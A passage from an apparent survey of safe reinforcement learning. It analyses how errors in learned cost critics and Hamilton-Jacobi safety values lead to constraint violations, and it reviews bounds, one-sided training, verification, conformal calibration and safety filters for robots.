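They also applied the same perturbation to different parts of the learner. Perturbing only the policy markedly reduced the cost rate. Perturbing only the critic did not make exploration safer and could raise the cost, because the critic's squared error treats overestimates and underestimates alike. Perturbing both gave the best results. The perturbed critic has no tendency to overestimate cost, unlike the critics in CSC, CAL and USC, so this comparison doesn't show that caution belongs in the policy rather than the critic. Testing that would require comparing SHAPO with one of those methods on the same tasks. A designer could also combine SHAPO with a cautious critic, since it changes only the policy update.

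## How much violation a given error can cause

A cost critic can fit its training targets closely and still be wrong by most of the budget. Let ε be the largest one-step error, meaning the largest gap in any state between the prediction V̂_C(s) and the average of c + γV̂_C(s′) under the current policy. The critic's total error in a state is at most this gap plus γ times the error in the next state. The largest total error B therefore satisfies B ≤ ε + γB, which gives

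|V̂_C(s) − V_C(s)| ≤ ε / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, a one-step error of 0.02 can accumulate to a total error of 2, equivalent to 20 unsafe steps per episode. The robot's discounted limit is 2.5, so a policy that appears to be exactly at the limit could have a true discounted cost of 4.5, or 45 unsafe steps per episode. The one-step error adds only 0.0004 to the squared loss, so it would be hard to notice in the training log.

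The error reaches this maximum only if the critic is too low by 0.02 at every step. Achiam and colleagues give an exact version that holds for any critic:

J_C = E[ V̂_C(s₀) ] + (1 / (1 − γ)) E[ c + γV̂_C(s′) − V̂_C(s) ]

The first average is over starting states, and the second is over the states the policy visits, with later visits discounted. If the critic's estimate is too low by 0.02 in a tenth of those states and correct in the rest, the starting prediction is off by 0.2, or two unsafe steps. Errors of opposite sign cancel, but a policy that prefers actions with low cost estimates makes this less likely. The safety paradox theorems also suggest that the critic's relative error may grow as violations become rarer.

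### The worst case for one policy update

For a single CPO update, Achiam and colleagues prove that

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²

where δ is the limit on the average KL divergence between the old and new policies. To find ε_C, take the new policy's expected cost advantage over the old one in each state, ignore its sign and pick the largest. A value of 0.1 is modest. In the example where the robot chooses equally between driving through a hazard and steering around it, the new policy reaches 0.1 by choosing the hazard 53.4% of the time.

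With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 0.1, the possible excess is

0.141 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001 ≈ 140

This guarantees nothing useful, because the discounted total of a cost of 0 or 1 per step can never exceed 100. The bound also allows 57 times the robot's limit, far more than the 1.63 times that Ji and colleagues measured for CPO on the car's goal task.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice in the bound, once to convert an average cost per step into a discounted total and once because the two policies visit different states. Slightly different steering at each step can add up to a different route. At γ = 0.9 the excess would be only 1.3, but the robot's limit would fall to 0.25, and a hazard 50 steps away would have a weight of 0.005.

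Achiam and colleagues also describe an update that includes the worst case in the constraint and so keeps every policy within the limit. If the current cost is 2.4, the predicted change is zero and ε_C is still 0.1, the KL divergence can be at most 5 × 10⁻⁹, about two million times smaller than 0.01. A policy that changes so little would probably have a smaller ε_C, which would allow a somewhat larger step. CPO uses a trust region of fixed size because steps with this guarantee would be too small.

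The bound assumes exact cost advantages and an exact value for the current cost, but the theorem behind it still holds when another function replaces the true value function, as long as the update subtracts the critic's average one-step error under the old policy. A wrong V̂_C therefore loosens the guarantee without invalidating it, and ε_C becomes the largest expected one-step error under the new policy. If the critic's errors raise ε_C from 0.1 to 0.12, the possible excess rises from 140 to 168.

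### Sampling error and deliberate caution

The bounds for the conservative safety critic (CSC) and for MICE keep CPO's worst-case term, which is U in the table. MICE adds an artificial cost near known hazards.

| Method | Bound after one update | Assumption about the critic |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | d + U | The cost advantages are exact |
| CSC | χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + U | The critic overestimates the average cost advantage by Δ |
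| MICE | d − I + U | The cost value function is exact before the method adds its artificial cost |

In the CSC bound, χ is the allowed probability of failure per episode and ζ is the error in the measured failure rate. Suppose χ = 0.1, ζ = 0.02 and Δ = 0.0005. At γ = 0.99, the deliberate overestimate lowers the bound by 0.05, to 0.07 + U. With δ = 0.0001 and ε_C = 0.0002, U is 0.028 and the bound is about 0.10. With the values from the CPO example, U is again 140, which makes the bound useless because a probability cannot exceed 1.

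Overestimation lowers the bound only if it applies to the cost advantage, which doesn't change when every prediction rises by the same amount. Δ is positive only if the critic overestimates risk more for the actions that the new policy favours than for other actions. A designer can't measure Δ directly because it depends on the true advantages.

The sampling error ζ can be large too. Bharadhwaj and colleagues state that it shrinks in proportion to the number of samples, which is faster than a simple average normally allows. If N independent episodes each end in failure or not, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives

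ζ ≤ √( ln(2/ω) / (2N) )

with probability at least 1 − ω. For 1,000 episodes and 95% confidence this is 0.043, more than the failure probability of 0.03 that their experiments allowed. Hoeffding's inequality is cautious when failures are rare, but even the ordinary margin of two standard errors would be about 0.011, a third of the allowance.

In the MICE bound, I is the expected discounted sum of the added costs. Gao and colleagues conclude that their bound is tighter than CPO's, which is true, but the difference is tiny in the running example. If I is 0.5, the guaranteed cost falls from 142.5 to 142. The gain also disappears during training as the added cost fades. The proof works with the true cost value function, so it shows the effect of a stricter budget and not the effect of correcting an underestimate. (It also averages the added cost over the old policy's states, although the theorem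 defines I for the new policy. If the new policy spends more time near known hazards, the proof supports a smaller reduction than the theorem states.)

### Average violation in primal-dual training

Analyses of Lagrangian training, also called primal-dual training, usually bound the average violation over a whole run. *Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Zeng, Doan and Romberg, 2021) studies a method that learns from one continuous stream of experience and updates the critic, the policy and the multiplier at every step. The critic takes larger steps so that it can keep up with the policy. The multiplier depends on the critic's estimate of the cost rather than on measured cost.

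Their bound on the average violation has several terms that shrink with longer training and suitable step sizes, plus one that depends on the critic:

( 4(2 − γ) / (1 − γ)² + 3 ) × average critic error

This coefficient is the product of two constants in their result. At γ = 0.99 it is about 40,400. The average critic error would have to be below 0.0000025 to guarantee an average violation of at most 0.1, or one unsafe step per episode.

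The error term in this formula is also larger than the error of a typical prediction. For each critic, Zeng and colleagues sum the squared errors over all state-action pairs and take the square root, then add the results for reward and cost. A cost critic that is wrong by 0.1 on each of 1,000 pairs contributes about 3.2. The reward critic's errors are included because they too can move the policy towards unsafe actions.

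The critic in this analysis is a lookup table, so its error can shrink to zero with enough data. Zeng and colleagues prove that the average violation then falls at a rate of 1/K^(1/6), up to a logarithmic factor, where K is the number of updates. With an exact critic, the rate would be 1/√K. Halving the bound on violation takes about 64 times as many updates with a learned critic and four times as many with an exact one. These rates are guarantees, and violation can fall much faster in practice. On a small grid with three unsafe bridges and one safe one, the method learned to take the safe bridge.

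### Critics that can't represent the true cost

A lookup table is impossible for a robot with continuous sensor readings. Xu, Ganesh and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm*, allow a more general policy and a linear critic, which predicts cost as a weighted sum of fixed features of the state. They constrain the long-run average cost per step, so there is no discount. After T steps of experience, the average violation is at most of the order

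√ε_bias + √ε_app + 1/√T

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The quantity ε_app is the mean squared error of the best linear critic, for whichever policy makes that error largest. The other constant, ε_bias, covers the limits of the policy's own form.

More data shrinks only the last term. On this scale, the robot's budget of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 is 0.025 per step. If ε_app is 0.0001, its square root is 0.01, which is 40% of the budget before any constants are applied. Reducing that term tenfold requires features that make the mean squared error 100 times smaller. Xu and colleagues expect both constants to be negligible with good features and a rich enough policy. Their theorem doesn't cover neural critics that learn their features during training, which most methods for robots use.

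The part that does shrink does so faster than in earlier work. The previous best rate for general policies in this setting was 1/T^(1/5), so a tenfold reduction took 100,000 times as much data, compared with 100 times at the new rate. To get the new rate, the designer must know the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps after which the robot's state hardly depends on where it started. Otherwise, the proof gives a slightly slower rate and applies only to very long runs. A rate of 1/T^0.4 requires T to be at least on the order of the mixing time to the power of 20, which is about 10²⁰ steps of experience even if the mixing time is only 10 steps.

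A convergence guarantee may also place no limit on violations. *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic and Constrained Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Panda and Bhatnagar, 2023) proves that two methods with linear critics approach a stationary point of the Lagrangian, where small changes no longer improve the objective. Reducing the squared gradient to at most ε takes on the order of ε^(−2.5) samples. But a stationary policy can still be unsafe. When the multiplier is zero, a policy that maximises reward alone is stationary however much cost it incurs. The methods met the average cost limit on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

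### What an average leaves unprotected

Suppose the limit on discounted cost is 2.5, and half the policies in a training run have a discounted cost of 5.0 while the other half have a cost of 0. The average is exactly at the limit, even though half the policies are at twice the limit.

Some definitions of violation let episodes that satisfy the constraint with room to spare offset episodes that violate it. Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, add up the shortfalls over all episodes and subtract the surpluses. This suits their example of energy systems, where supply and demand only need to balance in the long run, but not a robot whose careful episodes do not make up for its collisions. The bound of Xu and colleagues also averages costs above and below the limit. Zeng and colleagues state their result for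 the excess cost of each policy separately, which would rule out cancellation, but they prove it only for a single policy that reproduces the average behaviour of the whole run.

Even without cancellation, a bound on the average violation doesn't bound the final policy's violation. If 1,000 policies exceed the limit by 0.01 on average, 999 of them may be safe while the last exceeds it by 10, equivalent to 100 unsafe steps per episode. This is a practical concern in Lagrangian training, because the cost can keep swinging around the limit while its average settles. Deploying a policy chosen at random from the run gives some protection, because at most 10% of the policies can exceed the limit by 0.1 or more. Otherwise the average excess would be above 0.01.

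The total number of failures can also keep growing while the failure rate falls. Bharadhwaj and colleagues show that if the allowed failure probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of samples collected so far, the total number of failures after T samples grows no faster than √T. The failure rate then approaches zero, but four times as much training can still double the total, which may matter more than the rate for a physical robot.

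None of these results limits the cost of a single episode either, because J_C is itself an average over episodes.

### Tightening the budget

If a designer knows that the cost estimate is wrong by at most m, requiring

estimated cost ≤ d − m

ensures that the true cost is at most d. With m = 0.5, the robot's discounted limit falls from 2.5 to 2.0. The safety margin that improved CPO in its original tests works on the same principle.

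A safe policy may fail the stricter test because the critic can also overestimate its cost. A policy is sure to pass only if its true cost is at most d − 2m. With m = 0.5, this is 1.5, or 15 unsafe steps. With the error of 2 from the start of this section, the stricter limit is 0.5, and even a robot that never touches a hazard could have an estimated cost of 2 and fail. At a one-step error of 0.025, the margin equals the entire budget.

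Tightening therefore works only if some policy is comfortably within the original limit. Slater's condition makes this precise by requiring a policy π̄ and a slack ξ > 0 such that

J_C(π̄) ≤ d − ξ

The slack must be at least m for any policy to meet the stricter limit, and at least 2m to guarantee that some policy's estimated cost also meets it.

Slater's condition also limits how large the Lagrange multiplier has to be. At the best multiplier λ*, the optimal policy maximizes reward minus λ* × (cost − d), and its score on this measure equals its reward. The strictly safe policy's cost is at least ξ below d, so it scores at least its own reward plus λ*ξ. Therefore λ*ξ can't exceed the difference in reward between the two policies. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, that difference is at most 100, so λ* is at most 200 for a slack of 0.5 and 2,000 for a slack of 0.05.

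Zeng and colleagues use a bound twice as large and keep the multiplier below it throughout training. Xu and colleagues set a similar cap. The designer therefore has to supply a value for ξ. If that value is too high, the cap may be lower than the multiplier the policy needs, and the cost can stay over the limit no matter how long training continues.

### The price of strict satisfaction

The slack also determines how much reward can be lost under a stricter budget. Suppose the best policy earns a reward of 20 at a cost of 2.5, and a strictly safe policy earns 8 at a cost of 1.5, so ξ is 1. To meet a limit of 2.25, the robot could use the safe policy in a quarter of its episodes and the best policy in the rest, for an average reward of 17. Some other policy may do better, so the loss is at most 3. In general, tightening the limit by m reduces the reward by at most m/ξ times the difference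 in reward between the two policies.

If the critic's error vanishes as data accumulate, the margin can shrink too. Suppose a method's average violation over T steps is at most C/√T for any limit that leaves some slack ξ. Tightening the limit by C/√T removes the average violation, and the lost reward shrinks at the same rate. But the margin must be smaller than the slack, so T must exceed (C/ξ)² to ensure that the stricter problem has a solution. If C is 100, this takes more than 40,000 steps with a slack of 0.5 and more than 160,000 with a slack of 0.25.

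Zero average violation doesn't have to slow learning. Xu and colleagues list two methods, UC-CURL and PS-CURL, that achieve it while their reward approaches the optimum at a rate of 1/√T, the best possible. Both use lookup tables and learn a model of the environment. Triple-QA also uses tables and achieves zero average violation, but it learns no model and its rate is 1/T^(1/6). Reducing its reward shortfall tenfold therefore takes a million times as much data, compared with 100 times for the other two. Zeng and colleagues' method also learns without a model and has the same rate as Triple-QA, up to a logarithmic factor, but doesn't achieve zero violation, so strict safety may not be the reason for the slower rate.

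A small slack also weakens the guarantees in changing environments. Ding and Lavaei let the rewards, constraints and dynamics vary between episodes. When they assume a known slack ξ, their bounds on lost reward and on violation are both proportional to 1/ξ, so halving the slack doubles both bounds. If the total amount of change stays fixed, halving the bound on average violation takes about 8 times as many episodes with a lookup table and 16 times as many with linear features.

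Bharadhwaj and colleagues also derive a bound on lost reward in which a stricter failure threshold slows learning, as it did in their experiments. The threshold enters the bound through the factor

(1 − χ) + 4√(2δ) γ / (1 − γ)²

At δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second part is about 5,600, so lowering χ from 0.03 to 0 changes the factor by about 0.0005%. The bound is too loose at these values to explain the slowdown.

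The margin has to stay in place for as long as the critic's error does. With a linear critic, it has to cover the part of the violation that comes from √ε_app, which more data doesn't reduce. If that part is larger than the slack, no policy meets the tightened budget, and the designer needs better features or a looser limit.

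## Worst-case safety values and states wrongly judged safe

For a constraint that must hold at every step, such as a car never hitting a wall, the critic has to predict something other than total cost.

Let ℓ(s) be the safety margin in state s, such as the distance to the wall in metres. A negative margin is a violation. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, gives each state the value

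V(s) = max over policies [ min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(s_t) ]

The worst-case safety value V(s) is the smallest margin the system will ever have, starting from state s, if it acts as safely as it can. If V(s) ≥ 0, the system can avoid violations forever, and if V(s) < 0, a violation is certain whatever it does. Unlike a cumulative cost, this value depends only on the worst moment, so the limit is always zero and there is no budget to convert. The definition assumes that each action has one definite outcome. When wind or another driver can interfere, the usual approach is to assume the worst interference.

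The value satisfies the safety Bellman equation

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max_a V(s′) }

The worst margin from here on is either the present one or the worst one still to come.

### A car that can no longer stop

Suppose a car drives towards a wall. Each second it moves forward by its current speed, and full braking then takes 1 m/s off that speed. At 3 m/s it needs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 m to stop. If the driver brakes fully from 5 m away, this happens:

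| Time (s) | Distance to wall (m) | Speed (m/s) | V (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The car violates the constraint only in the last row, but V is −1 from the start because even with the hardest braking, the car would stop 1 m too far. If the car started 8 m away, V would be 2.

At 6 m/s the stopping distance is 21 m, so doubling the speed more than triples it. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect for a simulated car on a race track, where the region of safe positions shrinks inwards from the track's edges as the speed rises.

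A safety filter can use V directly. It lets any controller run until the next state would have a negative value, then switches to the safest action.

### Why discounting makes the value optimistic

A computer can solve the safety Bellman equation numerically on a grid of states, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. At 81 points per dimension, three dimensions need about 530,000 points and ten need about 10¹⁹. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) puts the practical limit at six state variables.

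Learning avoids the grid, but the equation is a poor training target because it can have many solutions. For a car parked 3 m from the wall with its engine off, the next state is the same as the present one and the equation becomes V = min{3, V}. Any value up to 3 satisfies it, so a critic that predicts −5 has no error to correct. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, therefore introduced a discounted version:

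V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), max_a V(s′) }

The equation for the parked car now has only one solution, V = 3. *λ-Reachability* (2026) explains that γ can stand for the probability that the episode continues, and that the solution approaches the original value as γ approaches 1.

For any smaller γ, the discounted value is at least as high as the true one, because it mixes in the present margin, which can't be smaller than the worst margin to come. A car 20 m from the wall at 6 m/s needs 21 m to stop, so its true value is −1. The discounted value is −0.45 at γ = 0.99 and +0.09 at γ = 0.98, so a critic that learned the second value perfectly would classify the car as safe.

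Wang and colleagues use γ = 0.9995 on their race track, which makes this bias small. One-step errors can still accumulate, as they do for cumulative cost, and at this γ an error of 1 mm can grow to 2 m. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a discounted equation that does not move the zero boundary.

### The sign of the error

Suppose a critic's prediction is wrong by half a metre for the car at 3 m/s, which needs 6 m to stop. If the prediction is too low, the filter brakes 6.5 m from the wall and the car stops half a metre short of it, so the error only shrinks the region the car may use. If the prediction is too high, the filter brakes at 5.5 m and the car hits the wall. Positions between 5.5 and 6 m are false-safe states, which the critic classifies as safe although no action can prevent a failure.

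Ordinary training penalises overestimates and underestimates equally. An error of half a metre in either direction adds 0.25 to the squared loss. DeepReach, a common baseline, trains a network to satisfy the continuous-time form of the safety Bellman equation, and its loss is also symmetric. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) compared DeepReach's values with grid solutions for two aircraft that must not collide. DeepReach's value was too high in 34% of states when three numbers described each state, and in 53% when six did.

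Fitting the equation more closely doesn't necessarily prevent unsafe states from being judged safe. The true value has creases where the best action changes, such as where swerving left and swerving right around an obstacle are equally good. Jang and Xiao prove that if a function has the right starting values and fits the equation everywhere except at such creases, it lies on or above the true value, so any error makes a state look safer than it is. Their proof assumes that nothing disturbs the system.

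A critic with a small average error can also be dangerously wrong near the boundary. If it is exact in 99% of test states and half a metre too high in the 1% just in front of the wall, its average error is only 5 mm. But a controller designed to go fast brakes as late as the filter allows, so every run may pass through that 1%.

### Training for errors on the cautious side

Two papers from November 2026 replace the equation with inequalities. In discrete time, the learned value W must satisfy, wherever W(s) ≥ 0,

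W(s) ≤ ℓ(s)  and  W(s) ≤ max_a W(s′)

From any such state, some action then keeps W from falling. The margin is always at least W, so it never becomes negative, and W has no false-safe states. A network that outputs −1 everywhere also satisfies both conditions, but the car could never drive, so training must also push W up.

Givens and colleagues build the first inequality into the network by making its output the margin minus a positive number. For the second, a loss term penalises the network wherever the inequality does not hold with at least a small amount ε to spare. A further term stops the network from classifying every state as unsafe, which it did when they removed the terms that push W up.

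They then used the learned values as safety filters. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision, with 400 starting states for each of three to five training runs:

| System | State dimensions | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, relative position | 3 | 26.5 | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| Two aircraft, absolute positions | 6 | 18.2 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Three vehicles | 9 | 15.5 | 12.6 | 4.2 |
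| Quadrotor | 13 | 8.5 | 8.1 | 5.2 |

Some of these collisions may have been unavoidable, because Givens and colleagues did not check that every start was safe. On the aircraft tasks, they also tested from starts that the grid solution confirmed as safe. With three dimensions, ConDR collided in none of the runs against a simple pursuer and in 0.4% of those against a learned one. With six dimensions and the learned pursuer, it still collided in 7.8% of runs, compared with 9.8% for DeepReach.

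In that six-dimensional task, ConDR misclassified 0.06% of unsafe states as safe, against 1.23% for DeepReach. Either the runs concentrate in those few misclassified states or the evasive action fails. The action can fail because the filter derives it from the slope of the learned value, and that slope can be wrong even where the value has the correct sign. DeepReach's predicted unsafe region overlapped the true one slightly better (0.950 against 0.924), so a designer who compared overall accuracy would have picked the less safe network.

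A simpler remedy is to keep DeepReach and raise the threshold at which its filter intervenes. This also eliminated collisions on the three-dimensional task, but the filter intervened 60% to 80% more often than ConDR's.

ConDR's theory guarantees that the exact solution of its training problem is never above the true value, and at most ε times the time horizon below it. A network that satisfies the stricter inequality everywhere also never exceeds the true value when the model of the dynamics is slightly wrong, as long as the error is within a limit set by ε. In practice, a trained network satisfies even the original inequalities only approximately. ConDR violated them in 1% to 3% of sampled states, compared with 25% to 52% for the baselines. If δ were the largest violation anywhere, adding δ times the horizon to the threshold would restore the guarantee. However, a finite sample can only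 establish a bound on the violation that holds for most states, so it can't determine δ.

Jang and Xiao train one network for many obstacle layouts, so a robot doesn't need to learn a new value when the layout changes. The network's input includes only the obstacles close enough to matter within the time horizon, up to six at a time. Training raises the average of W, penalises violations of the second inequality, and repeatedly searches for the layouts where the violation is worst.

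They tested a car with three state dimensions in nine settings with at most six obstacles nearby. The network classified 96.7% to 99.9% of the truly safe states as safe, with no collisions and no false-safe states beyond the tolerance of the grid solution. All six competing methods had false-safe states or collisions in at least one setting. In more crowded settings, the method merges neighbouring obstacles into larger ones, which reduced the share of safe states it recognised to between 86% and 94%. One cluttered scene also had false-safe states, all at merged obstacles larger than any in training. A run-time check on the input range flags such cases.

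In an ablation, the same network trained with the ordinary two-sided loss missed 0.69% of the safe states, compared with 0.89% under one-sided training. But it also judged some unsafe states safe, and collisions occurred in 0.14% of runs. One-sided training eliminated all of these observed failures while missing only 0.2 percentage points more of the safe states.

On a quadrotor with ten state dimensions, collision rates in three settings were between 0.01% and 0.13%. For a large room, Jang and Xiao also trained DeepReach separately on each scene. Only 0.7% of the states DeepReach judged safe were outside a reference set of safe states, but its own evasive actions led to a collision from 13% of the states it judged safe. Most of these collisions therefore happened because the fallback policy failed in states that were correctly labeled safe.

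Jang and Xiao do not claim a formal guarantee for the trained network. Their method assumes known dynamics without disturbances, and they test it only over a one-second horizon. ConDR is tested over a horizon of one time unit, so a state labeled safe in either paper may still lead to a collision later.

### Formal verification

A solver can sometimes prove that a network has no false-safe states at all. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, do this for a learned Q(s, a), which judges an action without needing a model of the dynamics at run time. With positive values meaning safe, they require two things of every state and action with Q(s, a) ≥ 0:

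- The present margin ℓ(s) is not negative.
- In the next state s′, some action a′ has Q(s′, a′) ≥ 0.

Together these conditions guarantee that a safe action is always available. The networks are piecewise linear, so a mixed-integer solver can search the whole space for a counterexample. Finding the best a′ during that search would be hard, so a second network proposes one. The proof remains sound because if the proposed action is safe enough, the best one is too. When the solver finds a counterexample, training continues on it and the solver searches again.

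Repeated corrections can shrink the verified safe set to nothing. This happened with an ordinary network in all four control tasks, which had three to six network inputs. Li, Hu and colleagues instead multiplied the outputs of two small networks, one that takes the state and one that takes both the state and the action, and obtained verified sets with sizes between 0.47 and 0.69. Before verification, the learned Q had classified parts of the hazards as safe in every task.

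Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, verify a value for one fixed backup controller. Earlier training corrected counterexamples one at a time, whereas they map out whole regions of violations and train on samples from them. The table shows how much of the region where the backup controller is safe each method certified, and the total time:

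| Task | State dimensions | Earlier method | Region-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9%, 4 min | 97.4%, 2 min |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3%, 97 min | 94.6%, 21 min |
| Model racing car | 4 | none within 150 min | 61.6%, 29 min |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 45.9%, 139 min | 45.0%, 33 min |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0%, 133 min | 69.9%, 29 min |

Verification thus became faster, but it still excludes about half of the usable region for the cart and pole. The networks have two hidden layers of 32 units, compared with three layers of 512 units in ConDR. No result here covers more than six dimensions.

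The proof also depends on the model, because Clement and colleagues verify a neural approximation of the dynamics and assume that it is exact within the certified region. In a realistic simulation with steering delay and sensor errors, the racing car's ordinary controller crashed in all five runs, the backup controller in four, and the filtered controller in none. The proof does not cover those disturbances, and five runs without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate of up to 45%. The filter also steered a physical model car around six obstacles on an unfamiliar track.

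### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction treats the critic as a black box and uses held-out trials to set a safety margin, so it works at any system size for which a designer can run enough trials. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, apply it as follows:

1. Collect n states, one from each of n separate runs.
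2. From each state, run the learned safe policy and record the value it really achieves.
3. Compute how much the critic overestimated that value, counting underestimates as zero.
4. Sort these errors and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the margin.
5. Subtract the margin from every future prediction.

With 99 calibration states and α = 0.05, the margin is the 95th smallest error. If that is 0.8 m, the filter intervenes once the predicted value of the next state is 0.8 m or less. The probability that the critic overestimates a new state's value by more than the margin is then at most 5%. This guarantee holds for any critic, but the new state must come from the same conditions as the calibration states (formally, they must be exchangeable). The 5% limit applies to the average over possible calibration sets, so the probability may be somewhat higher for a particular set.

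That 5% applies to all states together, including easy ones. If 96% of the calibration states lie on open road, where the critic is right, and 4% lie near obstacles, where it is badly wrong, the margin is zero. The guarantee still holds, but the car is unprotected near obstacles, where it needs the margin. The rate is also per state, so the chance of at least one error in a run of 200 steps can be much higher than 5%.

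Tabbara and colleagues tested a simulated car that had to overtake one vehicle and avoid an oncoming one, a problem with ten state dimensions. They trained five critics and calibrated each with 10,000 states. Without a filter, 46% of 50 test runs ended in a violation. With α = 0.06, the five filters reduced this to between 2% and 22%.

The critic with the largest margin had the most violations, and lowering α did not steadily make the car safer. Tabbara and colleagues attribute this to the small number of runs and to a change in conditions. A larger margin makes the safe policy take over earlier, far from danger, in states that were rare during its training. This changes the distribution the margin was calibrated on, which breaks the assumption behind the guarantee. Choosing the most favourable of the five critics at each step kept violations at 4%, close to the rate of the best single critic.

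Their second stage avoids this problem by testing the finished system, margin included, on fresh runs. Wang and colleagues give the rule for such tests. If k of N independent runs fail, the true failure rate is at most ε with confidence 1 − β, provided that

Σ_{i=0..k} C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. Two failures in 50 runs, the ensemble's result, limit the failure rate to about 12% at 95% confidence. A limit of 0.1% would take 2,995 runs without a single failure. This guarantee covers whole runs and needs no model of the dynamics, but only for starting states drawn in the same way as in the test.

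Even if the failure rate in test runs is very low, some states that the runs seldom reach may be wrongly judged safe. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) makes a related point about conformal sets, which contain a new sample with the stated probability but may not be close to the full set of states the system can reach. A solver that finds no counterexample rules out wrongly judged states, but so far this has been done only for small networks, and the result holds only for the dynamics the solver was given.

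## Errors after deployment

During training, an agent that acts on an underestimate of cost eventually incurs the real cost, and later updates correct the critic. After deployment, the critic's weights usually stay fixed, so an error that causes one violation can cause the same violation every time the situation recurs.

Conditions may also change after deployment, for example if the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one. Even if they don't, a different policy may take the robot to states missing from the critic's training data. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) had this problem on the harder car goal task of Safety-Gymnasium in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*. They trained a safety value on 2,000 trajectories from a policy that pursued reward, then used it to filter the same policy's actions. The filter's interventions changed which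 states the car visited, and the learned value was wrong in some of them.

### A safety filter step by step

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a typical filter, which repeats five steps:

1. Estimate the current state from the sensors.
2. Take the action that the task policy proposes.
3. Predict the next state and its worst-case safety value V.
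4. If V is above a threshold δ, carry out the proposed action.
5. Otherwise, carry out the action of a fallback policy, which training has taught to keep V as high as possible.

A filter built on a cost critic works in much the same way, but it compares the action's predicted cost with a limit.

Take the car that needs 6 m to stop from 3 m/s. Suppose that its controller holds this speed towards the wall, that the filter checks once per second, and that δ is 0.5 m. At 7 m from the wall, the next state would be 4 m away at 3 m/s, with a value of 4 − 6 = −2, so the filter brakes and the car stops 1 m short. The outcome changes if the critic is wrong:

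| Critic's error | Filter brakes at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 m | The car stops 1 m from the wall |
| 3 m too low | 10 m | Needless intervention: the car stops 4 m from the wall |
| 3 m too high | 4 m | Late intervention: the car hits the wall at 2 m/s |
| Wall not recognised | Never | Missed intervention: the car hits the wall at 3 m/s |

Raising δ to 3.5 m would prevent the late intervention, but with an accurate critic the same threshold would make the car brake at 10 m. A fixed threshold can therefore reduce one error only by increasing the other. Needless interventions are also easy to miss in a safety score. In the USC deployment tests, for example, some methods had zero cost because they rarely pressed the buttons.

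### Switches that come too late

In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) tested frozen critics alongside a task policy that was still learning. In simulation, they trained a safety policy and its critics to keep a cart's pole balanced or a drone in stable flight. They then froze both and trained the task policy to reach positions chosen at random.

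On the cart, the filter switched to the safety policy when the critics predicted that the cart would need more than 70 steps to return to a stable state, and switched back when the prediction fell below 30. The prediction was the average over the worst 10% of outcomes. This time estimate was unreliable on its own. The true return time is infinite in a state from which the safety policy cannot recover, but a neural network is continuous and tends to give such a state a finite value similar to those of neighbouring states. A second set of critics therefore estimated how close the system would come to failure.

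Twelve runs of 500,000 steps on the cart produced between 0 and 27 mistakes each, depending strongly on the pretraining. One of the four safety policies made no mistakes in any of its three runs, while another made more than 25 in a single run.

Every mistake on the cart happened while the safety policy was in control. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues conclude that the switch to it came too late, but the safety policy may also have failed in states from which a better one could have recovered. They blame insufficient pretraining in parts of the state space, which could cause either problem. In the failed episode they present as typical, the critics' estimates differed sharply before the mistake. The researchers suggest using this disagreement to trigger the switch, but they did not test it.

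Setting both thresholds to 30 eliminated mistakes on the cart, but the policy then reached few of its goals. With thresholds of 70 and 30, it reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for an agent trained without protection. On the drone, equal thresholds were safer than unequal ones, so the best setting for one robot may be a poor choice for another.

### World models that predict a safe outcome

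For hazards such as spilling a drink or toppling a tower, no sensor measures the distance to failure. Many recent filters therefore use a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how each action changes that state. The safety value is trained on these predictions, so if the world model wrongly predicts a safe outcome, the safety value learns the same error.

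In an extreme case, Seo and colleagues trained a world model on data from a simulated car that never drove into a certain forbidden region. When they used the model to predict such a drive, the predicted car suddenly appeared in a safe place elsewhere on the map. A filter trained on this prediction would treat the region as harmless.

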